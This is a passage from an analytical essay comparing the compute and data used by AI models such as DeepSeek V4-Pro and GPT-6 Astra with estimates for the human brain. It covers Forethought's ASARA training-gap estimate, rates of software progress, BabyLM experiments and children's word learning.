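| Training compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| Running compute (FLOP per token) | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^11 |

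These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general. The larger model needs 70% less text than the smaller one, but takes three times as much compute to train and ten times as much to run. It would take less compute to train only if it needed less than a tenth of the text. A company working with a rare language might still choose the larger model because no more text exists, while a company with plenty of text and millions of users would choose the smaller one.

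Training efficiency and running efficiency often improve together, though not always at the same rate. Forethought considers a discovery that makes a model Z times smaller with no loss of performance. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that the best amount of training data grows in proportion to the size of the model. The smaller model therefore also needs Z times less data, so running efficiency improves by a factor of Z and training efficiency by Z². Other discoveries improve both about equally. Forethought therefore expects a fourfold gain in training efficiency to bring a two- to fourfold gain in running efficiency.

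Some techniques reduce the cost of running a model but not of training it. Developers can remove parameters after training, store numbers less precisely, or reuse earlier results when a model rereads the same text. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. This can raise the total training cost, because someone has to train the large model first.

The brain may be an extreme case of a large network trained on little data. Forethought treats its roughly 10^14 synapses as parameters and assumes it takes in one data point a second, or 10^9 in thirty years. The 6ND rule then gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the usual estimate of the brain's lifetime compute. Under the Chinchilla paper's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a network of that size would need two million times as much data. If that rule held for brains, a smaller network trained on more data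 could match the brain with 4 to 5 OOMs less compute. The rule may well not hold for brains, and the rate of one data point a second is arbitrary. But the brain could need so little data partly because it uses so much computation on each data point.

### Running a model at the speed of thought

Comparing the compute needed to run a model and a brain requires assuming a speed for human thought. People speak at two or three words per second, so if thought is a few times faster, 10 tokens per second is a reasonable round number. At that speed, V4-Pro uses about 10^12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the usual estimate of 10^15 for the brain. Kimi K3, the largest publicly downloadable model as of July 2026 according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. It would use about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s at the same speed.

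The companies with the strongest models don't disclose the models' sizes, so researchers estimate them from what the models have memorised. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses memorised passages of well-known text to put a lower bound of 433 billion parameters on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models with questions about increasingly obscure facts and used 93 models of known size to convert scores into parameter counts. By this method, several closed models were plausibly larger than the largest open one at the time. The estimates can easily be off by a factor of three in either direction. They are also for total parameters, whereas running compute depends on active parameters. If a closed model had a trillion active parameters, about ten times as many as Kimi K3, it would use 2 × 10^13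 FLOP/s at the assumed speed, which is still 50 times less than 10^15.

Large models seem to run on roughly 2 to 3 orders of magnitude less compute than a brain. Given Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain, V4-Pro would use 10 to 100,000 times less compute than the brain.

This comparison is per second of output, but the amount of work done in a second varies. A model may need many more tokens than a person would to do the same task. DeepSeek's V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters, about a quarter as many as V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash does about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it has more tokens to think with. If it needs four times as many tokens, it uses about as much compute as V4-Pro. Likewise, if V4-Pro needs 1,000 tokens for every one that a person would need, it loses its advantage over the brain.

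The quality of the work matters even more, because if no number of tokens gets a task done properly, F_AI has no value for that task and so there is no ratio to calculate. Epoch AI tried six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, according to a November 2026 summary in its *Our latest work*. But *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of AI work that very few people could do at all, such as constructing a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. Running efficiency therefore has to be measured task by task.

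Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers. They counted only tasks that AI could already do, which they called a narrow set.

The brain's 10^15 FLOP/s also covers seeing, moving and everything else it does, while V4-Pro's 10^12 covers only text. Counting just the part of the brain that works on a problem would reduce the model's advantage, though a person can't switch off the rest.

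Forethought avoids these difficulties by assuming that a FLOP is as useful in an AI as in a human brain, so a company with 10^21 FLOP/s could run the equivalent of a million people. With V4-Pro, the same computing power could in principle support a billion streams of text at 10 tokens per second. Forethought's assumption gives each AI researcher 1,000 times as much compute as one of those streams. The researcher could use it for a larger model, more thinking or both. If AI researchers need less compute than that, the company could run more of them than Forethought assumes.

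### Falling running costs

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that it fell 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Emberson and Roodman that found an average decline of 13-fold a year on reasoning, mathematics and science tests. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The fastest declines were the most recent, so Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

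Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies compete harder, neither of which is a software gain. For software alone, Genewein and colleagues use a rate of about 3-fold a year, or one order of magnitude about every two years, based on Gundlach and colleagues' results for models with public parameters.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, looked at the prices of whole classes of model instead of the price of a fixed ability. Token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and the price of the cheapest class halved every 1.1 years. But the prices of flagship models showed no clear trend, because models that reason at length cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't. These findings are compatible because a given ability gets cheaper every year while companies keep selling new abilities at the old price or more.

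DeepSeek's models can be compared without relying on prices. V4.1-Flash activates 8 or 16 billion parameters, and V4-Pro activates 49 billion. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that V4.1-Flash, before its final stages of training, performs on a par with V4-Pro. By the 2N rule, running compute per token fell by a factor of 3 to 6 between these two models, which were described in the same year.

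Benchmarks may exaggerate the gains from distillation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* notes that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in general. It also suggests that a model below some size can't be a good general agent, however developers distil it.

Knowledge of facts seems especially hard to compress. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that newer models had no more knowledge of obscure facts than older models of the same size. But scores on a test of graduate-level science questions rose by about two percentage points a month for models of a fixed size. Developers can shorten a chain of reasoning, but they still have to store facts such as founding dates somewhere. This need for storage limits how small a model can be more than it limits how little arithmetic the model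 can do. In mixtures of experts, the total number of parameters predicted factual knowledge better than the number of active parameters, so developers can keep rare facts in experts that seldom run.

Idle experts still take up memory, which FLOP counts don't measure. When a model writes, the chips repeatedly fetch parameters and stored context, and they often have to wait for data. In another November summary, Epoch AI estimated that the world's chips could do 4.6 times as much work for AI agents as a year earlier, while their raw computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. Its measure accounts for memory and communication between chips. Running costs can therefore fall faster than FLOP counts suggest, even when the software stays the same.

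### Energy per operation

People often compare the brain's 20 watts with the megawatts that a data centre draws. That comparison mixes software with hardware, because

energy per task = FLOP per task / FLOP per joule.

Software largely determines the FLOP per task, and hardware largely determines the FLOP per joule. At 10^15 FLOP/s and 20 watts, the brain does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Davidson and colleagues put current chips at about 10^13, a fifth of the brain's figure. At that efficiency, a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s would draw 100 watts. Byrnes's 2021 figure for the same speed is 200 kilowatts, 2,000 times as high, probably because it reflects older machines or more precise arithmetic.

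The brain's advantage in energy efficiency is also uncertain. Carlsmith's range puts the brain between 5 × 10^11 and 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, so chips may be anywhere from 20 times more efficient to 500 times less efficient.

Current chips and the brain are both far less energy-efficient than Landauer's principle allows. Davidson and colleagues start from a maximum of 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases 8 bits, which they round up to 10 per FLOP to allow for intermediate steps. This gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about 6.5 OOMs above current chips and 5.8 above the central estimate for the brain. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that current chip technology can deliver about 2 of the 6.5 OOMs. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in theory go beyond the limit.

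Training V4-Pro took 10^25 FLOP. On chips that always ran at their full efficiency of 10^13 FLOP per joule, that would use 10^12 joules, or about 280 megawatt-hours. A brain uses 2 × 10^10 joules in thirty years, which is 50 times less. The training run uses 10 times as much computation as the brain, and its chips use 5 times as much energy per FLOP. Better chips could remove the factor of 5 without any change to the software.

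### Which software gains each comparison measures

When running efficiency improves, a company can run more copies of a model on the same chips or let each copy think for longer. Forethought measures software progress by the number of copies. Software has doubled when a company can run twice as many copies, or when the models have improved in an equally useful way.

Better training compute efficiency lets a company train a more capable model with the same chips. Forethought guesses that doubling it is worth as much as quadrupling the number of copies. G measures training efficiency, so a model that takes little compute to run can still have a large G.

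Sample efficiency matters most where data is scarce or slow to collect, as when a medical trial takes years to give one result. Even if it saved no compute, better sample efficiency in these areas could let AI systems learn jobs that they cannot learn today however much compute they use.

People learn from far less text than language models do, but this doesn't show by itself that the models waste computation. Training V4-Pro takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per token. By the usual estimate, a brain uses enough compute each second to train V4-Pro on 3,400 tokens, while a person listening to speech hears two or three words in that time. The model could therefore train on about a thousand times as much text as the listener hears, for the same computation.

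Closing the data gap might not reduce G either, since many ways of learning more from each example take extra computation. Suppose a new method let DeepSeek train V4-Pro on 33 billion tokens instead of 33 trillion, a 1,000-fold improvement in sample efficiency. If the method went over every token 1,000 times, training would still take 10^25 FLOP.

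## The gap in training compute between AI systems and the brain

If a brain takes 10^24 FLOP to reach adult expertise, then G, the gap between AI software and the brain, depends on how much training compute an AI system needs to reach the same level. No company has yet trained a system that can replace human experts in every part of their work, so forecasters have to guess this amount too.

Forethought's August 2025 report, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, makes the guess for AI that can do all the research at an AI company. They call it ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", and define it as AI that could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They assume that a company trains it with 10^28 FLOP, so

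G = log(10^28 / 10^24) = 4.

Davidson and Houlden widen this to a range of 2 to 6 OOMs because both amounts of compute are uncertain. Uncertainty about the brain alone is enough to produce that range, since a lifetime total of 10^22 FLOP gives a gap of 6 OOMs and a total of 10^26 FLOP gives a gap of 2. If ASARA could also take ten times more or less compute than they assume, the range would be 1 to 7 OOMs, though reaching either extreme would require large errors in both estimates that both widen or both narrow the gap.

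The figure of 10^28 FLOP is a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest AI company could manage by the end of the decade. It is therefore a guess about how much compute a company will have and when, and nobody has measured how much is needed to automate AI research. If 10^27 FLOP were enough, the gap would be 3 OOMs. The gap would be smaller for an early ASARA than for one trained later with more compute.

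Six months earlier, Davidson and colleagues had arrived at 5 OOMs by starting from a hypothetical GPT-6. They assumed that OpenAI would increase training compute as much between GPT-4 and GPT-6 as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4, or roughly 4 OOMs. Adding that to GPT-4's 10^25 FLOP gives 10^29. The estimate for the brain was the same in both versions, so the whole difference comes from the AI estimate. The August version is better because it starts from an ability. G compares what two learners need to reach the same level, and we can't infer what level a model will reach from its place in a product line.

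OpenAI has since released a GPT-6. According to New York Times figures given by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 calculations, about a hundredth of the February assumption. Using that number in the February calculation would reduce the gap from 5 orders of magnitude to 3.

### Why each FLOP has to be equally useful

Both calculations assume that a FLOP does as much useful work in the trained AI as in a human brain. This assumption matters because companies can partly substitute running compute for training compute. A weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one if it thinks for longer or if the company runs more copies of it. Comparing training compute is therefore only fair if the trained AI can do the same work as the brain with the same running compute.

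Forethought makes the assumption because it fits the definition of ASARA. A company that trains ASARA at 10^21 FLOP/s would need 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months, to perform 10^28 FLOP. The same chips could then run the equivalent of a million people. A company with 1,000 researchers needs the equivalent of 1,000 × 30 × 30 = 900,000 people to meet the definition. So the assumption is consistent with the rest of the scenario, but no independent evidence supports it.

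Forethought treats a tenfold gain in training efficiency as worth 100 times as many copies. This suggests that if a FLOP in ASARA were only a hundredth as useful as one in a brain, ASARA would need another OOM of training efficiency to compensate, and the gap would grow from 4 OOMs to 5. If ASARA's FLOP were 100 times as useful as the brain's, the gap would shrink to 3 OOMs.

The exchange rate comes from toy machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity, whose results differ somewhat. Using these rates, the adjustment would be between 0.8 and 1.2 OOMs. The adjustment also makes sense only for work that extra copies can help with, because if a model can't do a task at all, a million copies may not be able to do it either.

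On tasks they do well, current models probably get more out of each FLOP than brains do. For example, DeepSeek's V4-Pro produces text at roughly the speed of thought using about a thousandth of the brain's estimated compute. If it did a job as well as a person and in as few words, applying Forethought's exchange rate would reduce the gap for that job by 1.5 OOMs.

An error in the estimate of the brain's rate of computation affects the comparison twice. If the true rate is 10^16 FLOP/s, the lifetime total is 10^25 FLOP and the training gap falls to 3 OOMs. ASARA, as defined, would then also do a person's work on a tenth of the compute that a brain uses, which narrows the gap by another half an OOM, to 2.5 OOMs.

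### The largest training runs so far

The following table compares some large training runs with the brain's 10^24 FLOP. The figures for V4-Pro and GPT-6 Astra were given above and in the previous section, and the rest are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Year | Training FLOP | OOMs above 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.2 |
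| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 2.7 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 10^25 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10^27 | 3.0 |

The training run for xAI's Grok 4 is the largest in Epoch AI's list of key findings. The higher figure for GPT-6 Astra is plausible given the hardware. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as calling GPT-6 Astra's run the company's first on more than 100,000 chips. At an average of 10^15 FLOP/s each, 100,000 chips would perform 10^27 FLOP in just under four months.

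Some of the other numbers are rough. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and thinks the true one is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. When companies disclose too little, Epoch sometimes estimates compute from a model's test scores. On models whose compute was known, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, or about a third of an OOM. That error is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain. But estimates based on test scores are poor evidence about software progress, because they overstate the compute used by models with unusually good software.

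All the figures cover only the training run that produced the final model. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though training GPT-5 took less. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Leaving out the experiments seems reasonable, since the brain's compute total leaves out the evolutionary search that produced its design.

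Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, companies would go from 10^27 FLOP to the 10^28 FLOP that Forethought assumes for ASARA in about 17 months. Growth has not been that regular. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that OpenAI had too few chips in 2025 for a much larger run, and that training models to reason gave it similar gains for much less compute. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. He did not expect another attempt at pretraining on that scale before 2027. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before developers train it to reason and follow instructions.

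The compute needed for any fixed ability, such as doing everything that GPT-4 could do, fell between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Training compute still rose from 1.3 OOMs above 10^24 to 3, because OpenAI used the extra compute to get a more capable model. The increase therefore doesn't mean that AI is falling further behind the brain. A model's distance from 10^24 equals G only if the model is about as capable as a human expert, and whether it is depends on the subject.

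### Different gaps for different skills

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solves 98% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics questions. The model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. The two percentages are not directly comparable, but very few people could solve the mathematics problems, while millions do office work on a computer every day.

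Model rankings also vary by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses an index that combines many tests. GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 points to 164, and its 170 in mathematics is a record, but it trails in software engineering, 164 to 167. Genewein and colleagues add that current models still struggle to make robust decisions in interactive environments. They also describe a fairly broad consensus that today's methods need additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training, for AI to reach human level in general.

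Each skill therefore has its own gap. If a 10^27 FLOP training run produces a model that matches experts at a skill, that skill needs at most 10^27 FLOP, so its gap is at most 3 OOMs. The gap may be much smaller, because a smaller run might have been enough. If the model falls short of experts, the gap is more than 3 OOMs with the software available at the time, and it could be infinite if no amount of compute would teach the skill with that software. GPT-6 Astra therefore gives an upper limit of about 3 OOMs for many kinds of mathematics, but no upper limit for the skills it lacks.

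The comparison also leaves out breadth. Nobody is an expert in algebraic geometry, tax law, Hungarian and network security, but a language model may be quite good at all four after a single training run. At 10^24 FLOP each, training 1,000 human specialists takes 10^27 FLOP, about as much as training GPT-6 Astra. If a model trained with that much compute matched 1,000 different specialists, its training would already be as efficient as theirs.

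That calculation overstates the model's learning efficiency, because each of the 1,000 people also had to learn to see, walk and talk, while one model needs to learn such basics at most once. Still, a company that only wants an AI researcher is paying for a lot of other knowledge. It could save compute by leaving some of that knowledge out, but nobody knows how much, because learning about one subject can help with another.

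ASARA is a useful reference point partly because it makes clear which skill to measure. Fully automating AI research requires every skill the research involves, so the 4 OOMs apply to the skill that is hardest for AI to learn. By the time AI learned that skill, it would probably have been ahead of human experts in other parts of the job for years, and its training in those parts might already be as efficient as a person's or better. A single figure for G therefore overstates the remaining gap in the subjects where AI is strongest.

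### How quickly software has improved

The past rate of software progress gives some idea of how long the gap might last. Epoch AI's review of the evidence describes two ways to measure this rate. Researchers can compare AI systems that reached the same level of ability in different years and see how fast the training compute fell. Or they can fit a statistical model that relates the ability of many systems to their compute and release dates.

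The commonly used figure of 3-fold a year comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on the pretraining of language models, which relied mainly on the statistical approach. After an update to the data, the estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. A 2025 paper, also by Ho and colleagues, gave 6-fold, with a range from 2-fold to 50-fold across model families. Other methods in that paper gave 10-fold and 20-fold. For image recognition, where the records go back further, Genewein and colleagues report about 3-fold a year over the past decade.

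The intervals are wide because there are few suitable models, and companies often keep their training compute secret. Estimating the rate of progress from just two models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240 million-fold (5^12) in a year. It is more likely that xAI's software was worse than OpenAI's, and that little of the gap came from progress during that month.

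The same fact is a problem for the statistical approach, because the 2024 paper assumed that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, who has published an estimate of 3-fold a year with two colleagues, argued that this assumption could make the measured rate much too high or too low, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

A simpler check gives a result similar to the published estimates. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did five years earlier, but it does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this comparison, Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improved 2- to 5-fold a year. The review's rough overall guess, which includes training after pretraining, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

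The time to close a gap at a constant rate, in years, is the number of OOMs divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly gain. A gap of 4 OOMs takes 4 / 0.477 = 8.4 years at 3-fold a year and 4 / 0.778 = 5.1 years at 6-fold a year. The table gives other combinations.

| Gap | 2-fold a year | 3-fold | 6-fold | 10-fold | 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
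| 4 OOMs | 13.3 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 OOMs | 19.9 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 3.5 |

These times are based on the pace of human researchers and are counted from when a company first trains ASARA. The pace could be quite different once ASARA is doing the research. A fall of 4 OOMs also has little precedent. Forethought points out that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 OOMs in three years, and that Epoch AI had found no examples of much larger gains over any period.

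### Gains from better data and larger scale

Extrapolating the measured rates makes sense only if they reflect a kind of progress that can continue. In its review, Epoch AI doubts that they do. If software efficiency improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times more efficient than that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two networks are not very different in design.

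Better training data probably explains much of the difference. Early models learned from raw web pages, whereas developers now filter the text heavily and generate a lot of it artificially to teach the tasks they care about. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can greatly reduce the compute needed. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train.

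But somebody had to train BERT first. Counting both runs, the total was 103% of the original compute, and estimates of software progress usually count only the 3%. Suppose that a company trained ASARA with 10^28 FLOP and then distilled it into an equally capable model with 10^24. By the usual measure, the company would have closed the whole gap. It would have a much cheaper way to reproduce an ability it already had, but it still couldn't train such a system from scratch with less than 10^28 FLOP. (People learn from others as well, and the brain's 10^24 FLOP doesn't include what their teachers' brains did.)

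Gains from filtered or specially written data are more like the progress the extrapolation requires, since they can reduce the compute needed to reach new abilities. But they may be limited to the tasks the data covers, and they do not improve the learning algorithm. If an AI system reached expert level with 10^24 FLOP because its data was 100 times better than a person's education, its algorithm would still be 100 times less efficient than the brain's.

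The other complication is that some innovations help large training runs more than small ones. The review's main source is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which reports experiments on networks of different designs and sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extended to 10^23 FLOP, the trend implies a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, most of it from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

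If that is right, much of the progress researchers measured each year came from growth in compute. Companies didn't have to keep finding equally valuable new ideas, because the old ones became more valuable with each larger training run. If compute were held constant, as in Forethought's scenario, those gains would stop.

Closing the gap with the brain is harder still, because it means reaching the same ability with less compute, and an innovation that works best at large scale loses some of its value as compute falls. In the experiments, a 30-fold increase in compute made the Transformer's advantage about four times as large. If the same pattern held between 10^24 FLOP (the brain) and 10^28 FLOP (ASARA), the advantage would be nearly 50 times smaller at the brain's level of compute than at ASARA's. This is only an illustration, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and nobody has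 tested whether the pattern holds at these larger scales.

Forethought makes a rough correction for the same problem when it estimates how much research each improvement takes. In image recognition, Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, but OpenAI, which followed a single fixed level of ability, found a doubling time of 16 months. Forethought therefore multiplies its estimate by 9/16. The same correction would lengthen the times above from 8.4 years to 14.9 and from 5.1 years to 9.1.

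But larger scale can't be the whole explanation. According to Epoch AI's review, models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than larger scale does. The Transformer study also accounts for gains of only 2.23-fold a year, well below the review's guess of 10-fold.

Most published rates of software progress also miss much of what companies gain after pretraining, because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use at that stage. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency on science and mathematics tests. That gain equals one of the 4 orders of magnitude between ASARA and the brain, though developers can introduce reasoning only once.

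## How much less data people need, and how to count it

By about age 13, a child has heard roughly 100 million words. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words, since a token is on average a little shorter than a word. That is 250,000 times what the child heard, a gap of 5.4 orders of magnitude.

The number of words a child hears is only roughly known. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that young children hear between 100,000 and 1 million words a month. At that rate, a child would hear 16 to 156 million words over 13 years. Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, allow for as many as a billion.

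Age 13 is also too early to stop counting, because the brain anchor concerns adult experts. A person who hears a million words a month has heard 360 million by age 30. Reading for two hours a day since age ten, at 250 words a minute, would add about 220 million. V4-Pro's training text is still about 40,000 times as large as the combined 580 million words, a gap of 4.6 OOMs.

However, these two learners end up with very different skills, so the ratio is not a fair measure of sample efficiency. V4-Pro knows far more chemistry and law than any 13-year-old. A better test is to train a model on only as many words as a child hears and see what it learns.

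### Models on a child's ration of text

Researchers have run that test every year since 2023 in a competition called BabyLM. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 10 million words for one track and 100 million for another. Since 2025 the rules have also limited entrants to about ten passes over the text.

The competition's main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares results from several years. The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and their pooled answers score 96%. By age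 five, after hearing about 50 million words, children handle syntax much as adults do.

A model comes close to human performance on ordinary grammar with about twice as many words as a five-year-old has heard, though it trains on them several times. The gap here is far smaller than 5 OOMs. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The Llama model's vast amount of extra training text evidently adds little to this skill.

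Rarer constructions are much harder for the small models. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", not the first, to the front. Children learn to do this, but Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on up to 100 million words hardly beat chance on forming questions. In one of the experiments they reviewed, models did no better with 50 million words than with 10 million. We can't calculate a data ratio for this skill from these results because the models never reach the human level.

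Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models and children work differently. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, warn against treating the current limits of such research as limits in principle. They note that earlier networks learned the wrong rule for forming questions, but that in a later experiment a different training objective led networks to the right rule from the same data. If that result holds more widely, part of the gap comes from the training method rather than a shortage of text.

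These experiments give little support to two popular explanations of children's success: that parents make language easy to learn by speaking simply, and that children meet simple sentences before complicated ones. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Many BabyLM teams have tried sorting their text by difficulty, without consistent gains. Children may still benefit from simple speech or good ordering, since they may use cues that a text model can't, such as who is talking and what they are pointing at.

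The small models are weakest on knowledge of the world. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes the entry that scored highest in the 100-million-word track on EWoK, a test of basic physical and social knowledge. It scored 59.5%, where guessing would score 50%. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that led the 10-million-word track on 8 September 2026, which was built by an autonomous AI research system. It averaged 42.25 over nine measures, compared with 41.80 for the best model from any other team. On a test of everyday physical judgement, the leading entries scored between 36% and 41%, where guessing would score 37.5%. A toddler who has heard 10 million words knows a good deal about how objects behave, and learned most of it by handling them.

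Some changes to training do save a lot of text. Mayer Martins and colleagues had a small model write 331,200 short stories, while a larger model graded each one for readability, coherence and creativity. A model that had read 90 million words and then had this practice, which used only 1 million further words of input, wrote better-rated stories than one that had read 500 million words. By that measure, 1 million words of practice replaced 410 million words of reading. But the grader was the same model that had supplied the feedback, and most of the student's other test scores barely changed. The grader had also done a great deal of reading of its own, which the student's word count leaves out. (A child's word count leaves out what the parents read, too.)

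The BabyLM results are mixed overall. Wilcox et al. (2025) concluded from the first competition that a human-scale amount of text can teach a model robust generalisations about language, but not yet by mechanisms plausible for a person. For example, a model makes ten passes over the same 100 million words, while a child hears most sentences once.

### What individual children hear

BabyLM's text is a mixture of conversation, children's books, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) instead used speech recorded by cameras that children aged 6 to 36 months wore at home. The researchers transcribed the speech from 20 English-speaking families, then trained a separate model on each family's transcripts, others on mixtures of families, and one on all the transcripts.

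The transcripts ranged from about 1,000 to 725,000 tokens per family and totaled 2.8 million. On a grammar test that uses only simple words, where chance is 50%, the larger of the study's two GPT-2 models averaged 55% when trained on a single family's transcripts. It scored 58% when trained on the largest family's and 67% when trained on all 20 families'. Mixing families without adding more text made little difference. Scores for world knowledge stayed at chance throughout.

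These models were trained on much less language than the children heard. At Frank's rates, a child hears 725,000 words in between three weeks and seven months, and the cameras caught only part of each child's day. The study therefore can't measure how large the gap is. It does suggest that grammar improves quickly with more speech, while knowledge of the world hardly improves at this scale. Feng and colleagues also trained models on up to 200 million words of invented family conversations written by GPT-4, and these models' grasp of meaning improved more. Some of that improvement may come from what GPT-4 had already learned about the world from a far larger body of text.

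Frank's August 2026 study looked at how learning changes with age. It used vocabulary checklists that the parents of 1,841 children, aged 8 to 36 months, had filled in at least three times. The languages were English, Norwegian and Japanese. Frank compares learning a word to filling a bucket, with each hearing of the word adding a drop. In the fitted model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

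t^κ,

where t is the child's age and κ (kappa) measures acceleration. If κ is 1, every drop is the same size, and a child twice as old has had twice as much evidence. Frank's estimates ran from 10.6 to 13.3. With those values, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by between 1,500 and 10,000. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" in one visit to the zoo.

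Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as many as a three-year-old has heard. Their κ stayed near 1, both within a single training run and across a series of models trained on increasing shares of the text.

Children's improvement at learning may explain a good part of the data gap, because a learner that gets better at learning pulls further ahead of one that doesn't. Frank suggests that children's memory and processing speed mature, and that the words and grammar they already know help them work out new ones. Standard training has no counterpart to this maturing of memory and processing speed.

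The main reason for caution is that the checklists record what children say. A one-year-old may understand a word for months before pronouncing it, so some of the acceleration is progress in speaking. This is unlikely to explain all of it, given how far the estimates are above 1. But the study also relies on how well a statistical model fits the data, and Frank did not run an experiment to change how fast any child learned.

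### Counting the other senses

A child doesn't learn about the world from words alone. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known estimate of the rest in a 2024 lecture at Harvard. LeCun counted 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, over the 16,000 hours that a child is awake in the first four years:

2 × 10^6 × 10 × 5.8 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes.

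A large training corpus of 10^13 tokens, at 2 bytes each, is 2 × 10^13 bytes. By this count, a four-year-old has taken in 57 times as much data as a language model trained on that corpus, and a 12-year-old about 170 times as much.

Several of these inputs need correcting. In 2006, Koch and colleagues measured the signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second down a million fibres. That is 10 bits per fibre, not 10 bytes. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so a second eye adds perhaps 20% and not 100%. With about 2 × 10^8 waking seconds by age 12, the total is

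10^6 × 10 × 1.2 × 2 × 10^8 = 2.4 × 10^15 bits, or 300 terabytes.

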